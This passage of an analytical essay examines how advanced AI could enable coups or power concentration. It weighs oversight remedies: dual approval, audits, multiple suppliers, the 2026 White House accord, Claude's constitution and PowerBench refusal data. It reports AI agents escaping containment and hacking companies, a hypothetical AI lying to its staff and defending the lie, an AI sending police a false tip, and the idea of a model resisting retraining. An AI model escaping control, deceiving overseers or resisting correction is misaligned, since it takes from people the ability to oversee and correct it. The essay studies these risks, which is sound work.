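Herd conceded that the same capabilities serve both purposes, but answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent people may put it off while somebody worse goes ahead. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the moral hazard worse. It adds to Yudkowsky's point that power tempts whoever holds it, because competition would also favour the people with the fewest scruples. An owner willing to risk nuclear war has options that a more careful one has ruled out.

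Still, if striking first is so effective, the first group with an AGI has a strong reason to act before a second group gets one. Herd later added to the post that the first groups will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky. He hopes they will declare a moratorium, share the benefits widely and eventually launch a Sovereign. The danger would then come from a few people who have exclusive access and have promised to give it up, instead of from many owners.

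The argument also depends on what kind of war AGIs would fight. Herd cites the writer Eli Tyre, who says that the need for a pivotal act depends on conflict favouring either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and on weapons that can be developed cheaply or quietly. Tyre and Herd both find this plausible. If the side with more computers and factories usually won, the police could mostly deal with a lone owner who had bad intentions.

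### Losing power without a coup

Most people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to keep going. Once AI does the work better, decision-makers come under pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist lose out to rivals. The changes reinforce one another. Companies can spend their profits from automation on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes further automation easier. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content.

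The underlying cause is the same as in an AI-enabled coup: people lose their leverage when nobody needs their work. But there is no plotter to stop, and the process would continue even if every operator followed every rule about using AI. Moral hazard therefore only partly explains how people might lose control of their future. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humanity as a whole could lose control permanently, so even the people who seemed to be in charge might not stay in charge.

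The two dangers can also occur together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a United States that still holds elections, where the candidate who promises the nicest material benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. It would be hard to say when anyone took power, but the result could well meet Stead and Hobbs's definition if nobody could undo it. Gradual automation also makes a later coup easier, because only five of the twenty officers may be left by the time somebody tries one.

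### AI that does not yet obey

A small group that plans to take power with AI needs the AI to obey, and the most advanced systems don't reliably do so. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

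*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The 23% estimate assumes obedient AI, so it excludes that case. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of obedient superintelligence this century should therefore put the risk of extreme power concentration by this route at about 2%, while someone who sees an 80% chance should put it at about 18%. For the first person, misaligned AI is clearly the bigger problem.

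In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the recent AI escapes seriously but thinks it unlikely that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force, because seizing that kind of power is much harder than many people suggest. His argument applies less to heads of government, who already command the armed forces and would have officials to install the new weapons for them.

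A coup also requires much less than perfect obedience. Human soldiers sometimes disobey too, so a plotter needs machines only somewhat more dependable than soldiers. AI might reach that standard long before anyone could trust it with a pivotal act, let alone with CEV. A cautious leader might wait for something better, but one who feared a rival or underestimated the risk of disobedience might not. If the AI then stopped obeying, the soldiers it had replaced, who could have refused the leader's orders, would not be there to resist the AI either.

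## Checks on the people who give the orders

If AI replaces the soldiers and clerks whose refusals used to stop coups, someone or something else has to be able to refuse. A second body could watch the operators, but Yudkowsky advises anyone who recommends this to "think hard about moral hazard in the overseers", who may be even less trustworthy than the programmers. An overseer who can give the AGI orders alone faces the same temptation as an operator.

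### Two signatures

Yudkowsky's remedy is that the programmers and the overseers must both agree to a task before the AGI carries it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody proposes an abuse and each body has a 5% chance of approving it. If their lapses are independent, both approve it 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. If their lapses have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is

0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6%

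That is about ten times higher, because when one body gives in, the other also gives in more than half the time. The table shows the chance that at least one abuse goes ahead, assuming the bodies judge each proposal afresh.

| Whose approval is enough | One proposal | Ten proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers alone | 5% | 40% |
| Either body alone, independent lapses | 10% | 64% |
| Both together, independent lapses | 0.25% | 2.5% |
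| Both together, lapses correlated at 0.5 | 2.6% | 23% |

An overseer who can act alone is worse than no overseer. Requiring both the programmers and the overseers to sign off helps a great deal, but much of the benefit depends on the two groups failing for different reasons. They will tend to fail together if the same president appoints both, if both fear the same foreign rival, or if both get their briefings from the AGI. Choosing overseers whose goals differ from the programmers' may therefore matter as much as choosing honest ones.

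A second signature also blocks some good tasks. If each body wrongly refuses one good task in ten, independently of the other, the pair will block 19% of good tasks. That could be harmful if the task is a pivotal act and a reckless rival is a few months behind.

Yudkowsky adds that the need for both sides to agree must hold "in practice", not only in the rules. His example is a body of overseers who could redevelop the technology within a month in a form that responded only to them. The programmers could still refuse an order, but this would only delay the overseers by a month. After that, either body could act alone, which is the worst row in the table. A veto also fails if the other side can get round it in some other way, such as programmers leaving with a copy of the AGI or a government sending police into the data centre.

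### The people in command

After Yudkowsky complained that there were no good AGI projects to join, an AI researcher asked him in 2017 what one would look like. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), grades projects on their command, secrecy, security, commitment to the common good, understanding of alignment and resources.

For command to be adequate, everyone in it, including every board member, has to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board must also not object if the technical leaders keep a way to erase the disks ready in case the board suddenly decides to make the AI public. Like the contributors' veto in CEV, this lets people stop something without choosing what happens instead. It also comes closer to working in practice than a contract clause, though its effect may last only until somebody rebuilds what was erased.

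Yudkowsky's bottom grade for commitment to the common good requires only that the people in charge not openly say how great dictatorship is so long as they get to be the dictator. An adequate project has an explicit long-run commitment to something like CEV. In the short run, its leaders put avoiding harm to humanity first and hold back from much of what seems to them a good idea. Yudkowsky doesn't consider a mission statement about humility or a fragile balance between humble commanders and others to be enough.

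These standards describe the right people but not how outsiders could recognise them. Yudkowsky is also very doubtful about the obvious outside supervisors. He says a single global project that doesn't answer to Trump, Putin or the UN Security Council is unrealistic, and he warns against trying to create one because the attempt would probably produce a more dangerous competitor. He wants overseers with a real veto but has no candidate.

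He also describes an abuse that extra signatures do not prevent. He expects the first Task AGI to be barely controllable and unable to defend anyone against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep preventing others from building one. Anyone who wanted to upload human minds, raise human intelligence or build the AGI that would run CEV would need the operators' permission, and by refusing it they could permanently deprive humanity of most of its future. A second body would be one more group able to block the handover. Letting either body launch the Sovereign alone would avoid that deadlock, but a corrupt body could then choose when to launch it and perhaps what goal to give it.

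### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers and governments to settle in advance which uses of powerful AI are legitimate and to build the limits into the systems, so that even a senior official can't order an AI to help with a coup. A plotter would then have to change the rules first, which other people might notice. But a leader who already controls the legislature may be able to change them openly. In a constitutional crisis, both sides will also claim to be the legitimate government.

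They propose audits as a remedy for secret loyalties. Watching how a system behaves may not be enough, since the treacherous military robot in their example passes its security tests. Auditors would also need to examine how the system's makers trained it, and those makers may include the person it secretly serves.

They also want several parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature or court, for example, could use its own AI to examine what the executive was doing. Sharing access can conflict with ordinary security. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at hacking, to selected organisations that could use it to repair their software. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls this a useful precedent, because important defenders could prepare before wider release. The restriction also left a handful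 of private actors to decide who could prepare.

Armed forces can protect themselves further by buying AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI does not reach every weapon. This works only if the products are independent, because two suppliers that build on the same underlying model could pass on the same flaw.

All of these remedies require somebody to appoint the auditors, write the rules or choose the suppliers. One reader of the coup report suggested, without quite endorsing the idea, that in a cynical world leaders would use the danger of a coup as a reason to put their own allies in charge of AI labs, so that any coup would at least be by their own side.

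### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a two-page voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor to assess them. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that any problems are fixed.

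The outside audit is more than many companies would have accepted a few years ago. But it covers dangerous capabilities, misalignment and models that break into other systems, so it might miss a model that did exactly what a corrupt chief executive told it to. Board members have the formal power to confront their chief executive and may be willing to use it, but the accord doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the chief executive's orders.

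Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord either. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. That could work if the rivals were eager to expose one another, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the same event that developers were "moving together as one". Such unity may help them agree on standards, but it is undesirable in companies that are supposed to catch each other's lapses.

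Companies have kept earlier promises of this kind unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public behaviour against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

The government could still become a stronger overseer. Three weeks after the accord, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the White House had told AI companies they must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". The announcement came after Anthropic's AI sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The requirement gives officials more say over companies, which helps if the companies are the danger, but it does nothing to stop a head of government who wants to misuse AI, and most of the likelier routes to a coup involve such a leader.

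### AI that refuses

The AI itself could also withhold its consent. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and published the current version in January 2026. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The document suggests judging legitimacy by whether people gain the power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

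This addresses the part of the problem that a Task AGI's safeguards do not, because it applies to orders the AI has understood correctly. But it has several gaps. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. The company can also rewrite the document, and according to *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic does not address who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. A critique in Lawfare argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model, and that treating Claude as a good person obscures this.

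*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, refuse requests for help with shifting power. The requests proposed no method, so a model could not be objecting merely to the means. The models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from another party, 14.5% of requests to disempower someone without any gain to the user, and 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense. They also refused 20.3% of control requests, which shifted no power but contained other things that models tend to refuse.

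Refusals of power grabs rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, while the controls showed no such rise. Models therefore seem to be reacting to something about taking power from many people, rather than just being generally cautious, as the closeness of 23.6% and 20.3% might suggest. They still helped, at least in part, with more than half of the society-wide requests. Some of that help may be harmless, since people can also take power from rivals by fair means, so the ideal refusal rate is well below 100%.

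Two other results matter more for moral hazard. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to about 35% for the least compliant, so a plotter with a choice of models could pick one that rarely refuses. Martorell and colleagues also found no detectable difference between newcomers and already dominant users within each kind of request, and only a modest effect when they pooled the power-shifting requests. The operators of an AGI would be about as dominant as anyone has ever been, so a good safeguard should subject their requests to more scrutiny.

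The test was also much easier than a real plot would be. Each model saw a single message, whereas a plotter could spread the work over thousands of orders that each look innocent. A model's owner could also retrain it if it refused, which nobody in the experiment could do. The models were tested with their reasoning switched off. Reasoning might help a model notice a plot, or it might lead the model to justify complying.

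Copies of a model are also a poor substitute for people who can each decide independently to refuse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a 41.3% chance of refusing to join a plot against society. If twenty AIs decided independently, the chance that all of them would join is 0.587²⁰, or about 0.002%. If they were copies that always made the same decision, it would be 58.7%. An army that buys its AIs from several suppliers regains some independence, provided the suppliers don't all train their models to obey the same person.

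### How much an AI should decide

An AI that always obeys does nothing to reduce the moral hazard. One that refuses corrupt orders has to judge its operators, and the more it relies on its own judgement, the closer it comes to being a Sovereign. But an AI that can only refuse still has much less power than a Sovereign, because it cannot impose a plan of its own, and its role is more like that of a third signature on each task.

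That third signature has to meet Yudkowsky's condition too, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how Claude may refuse. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but speaks for himself, lists safety as its highest priority, by which he means that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including decisions to shut it down or train a replacement. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), if the company engages in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but should still not deceive people, sabotage their work, escape or resist retraining.

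Corrupt leaders who controlled the training process could overcome Claude's refusal by retraining it. The refusal would probably only delay them, though perhaps long enough for an employee to notice and tell somebody. A model that resisted retraining would be a better obstacle to corrupt owners, but it would also obstruct honest owners trying to repair a model with bad values. Current training methods seem to produce faulty models often enough that Anthropic's choice to have Claude accept retraining is hard to criticize.

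Giving an AI even a limited right to refuse orders can make its faults harder to recognise. In a LessWrong discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter imagines staff catching Claude in a lie. Claude says the truth would have increased the risk to humanity. Some staff believe it, others don't, and the company never agrees that anything has gone wrong. Faults would be easier to diagnose in an AI with no right to refuse, because any disobedience would be a malfunction.

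Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

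Anthropic and Microsoft both want people to be able to switch their models off, but they emphasize different dangers. Anthropic tells its model that Anthropic itself might give an illegitimate order, while Microsoft's ranking deals most directly with an AI that slips out of control. Whether the ranking also protects against a corrupt human depends on which people count as being in control and whether the rules bind them too. If the operators can change the rules whenever they like, an AI that would fail a task rather than break a rule won't hold them back for long.

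### Who should command

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about which people should be in control. The company wanted to rule out two uses of its AI, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which are also two of the most useful tools a would-be dictator could have. Seen this way, Anthropic was trying to make the most dangerous orders require its approval as well as the Pentagon's.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change how the army's systems behave. A supplier with hidden aims could make such changes secretly, and Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for this danger. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, but it was still asking elected officials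 to accept a private company's judgement about military policy.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had by then asked the full court to rehear the case.

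Both cases were about whether officials had used their powers lawfully, a narrower question than who should command a very powerful AI. For now, the practical strength of Anthropic's veto depends on how easily the government can replace Claude. If a rival offers a comparable model without restrictions, the Pentagon can buy that one instead. Having several suppliers protects an army against a company with secret loyalties, but it also lets a government replace any company that refuses an order for good reasons.
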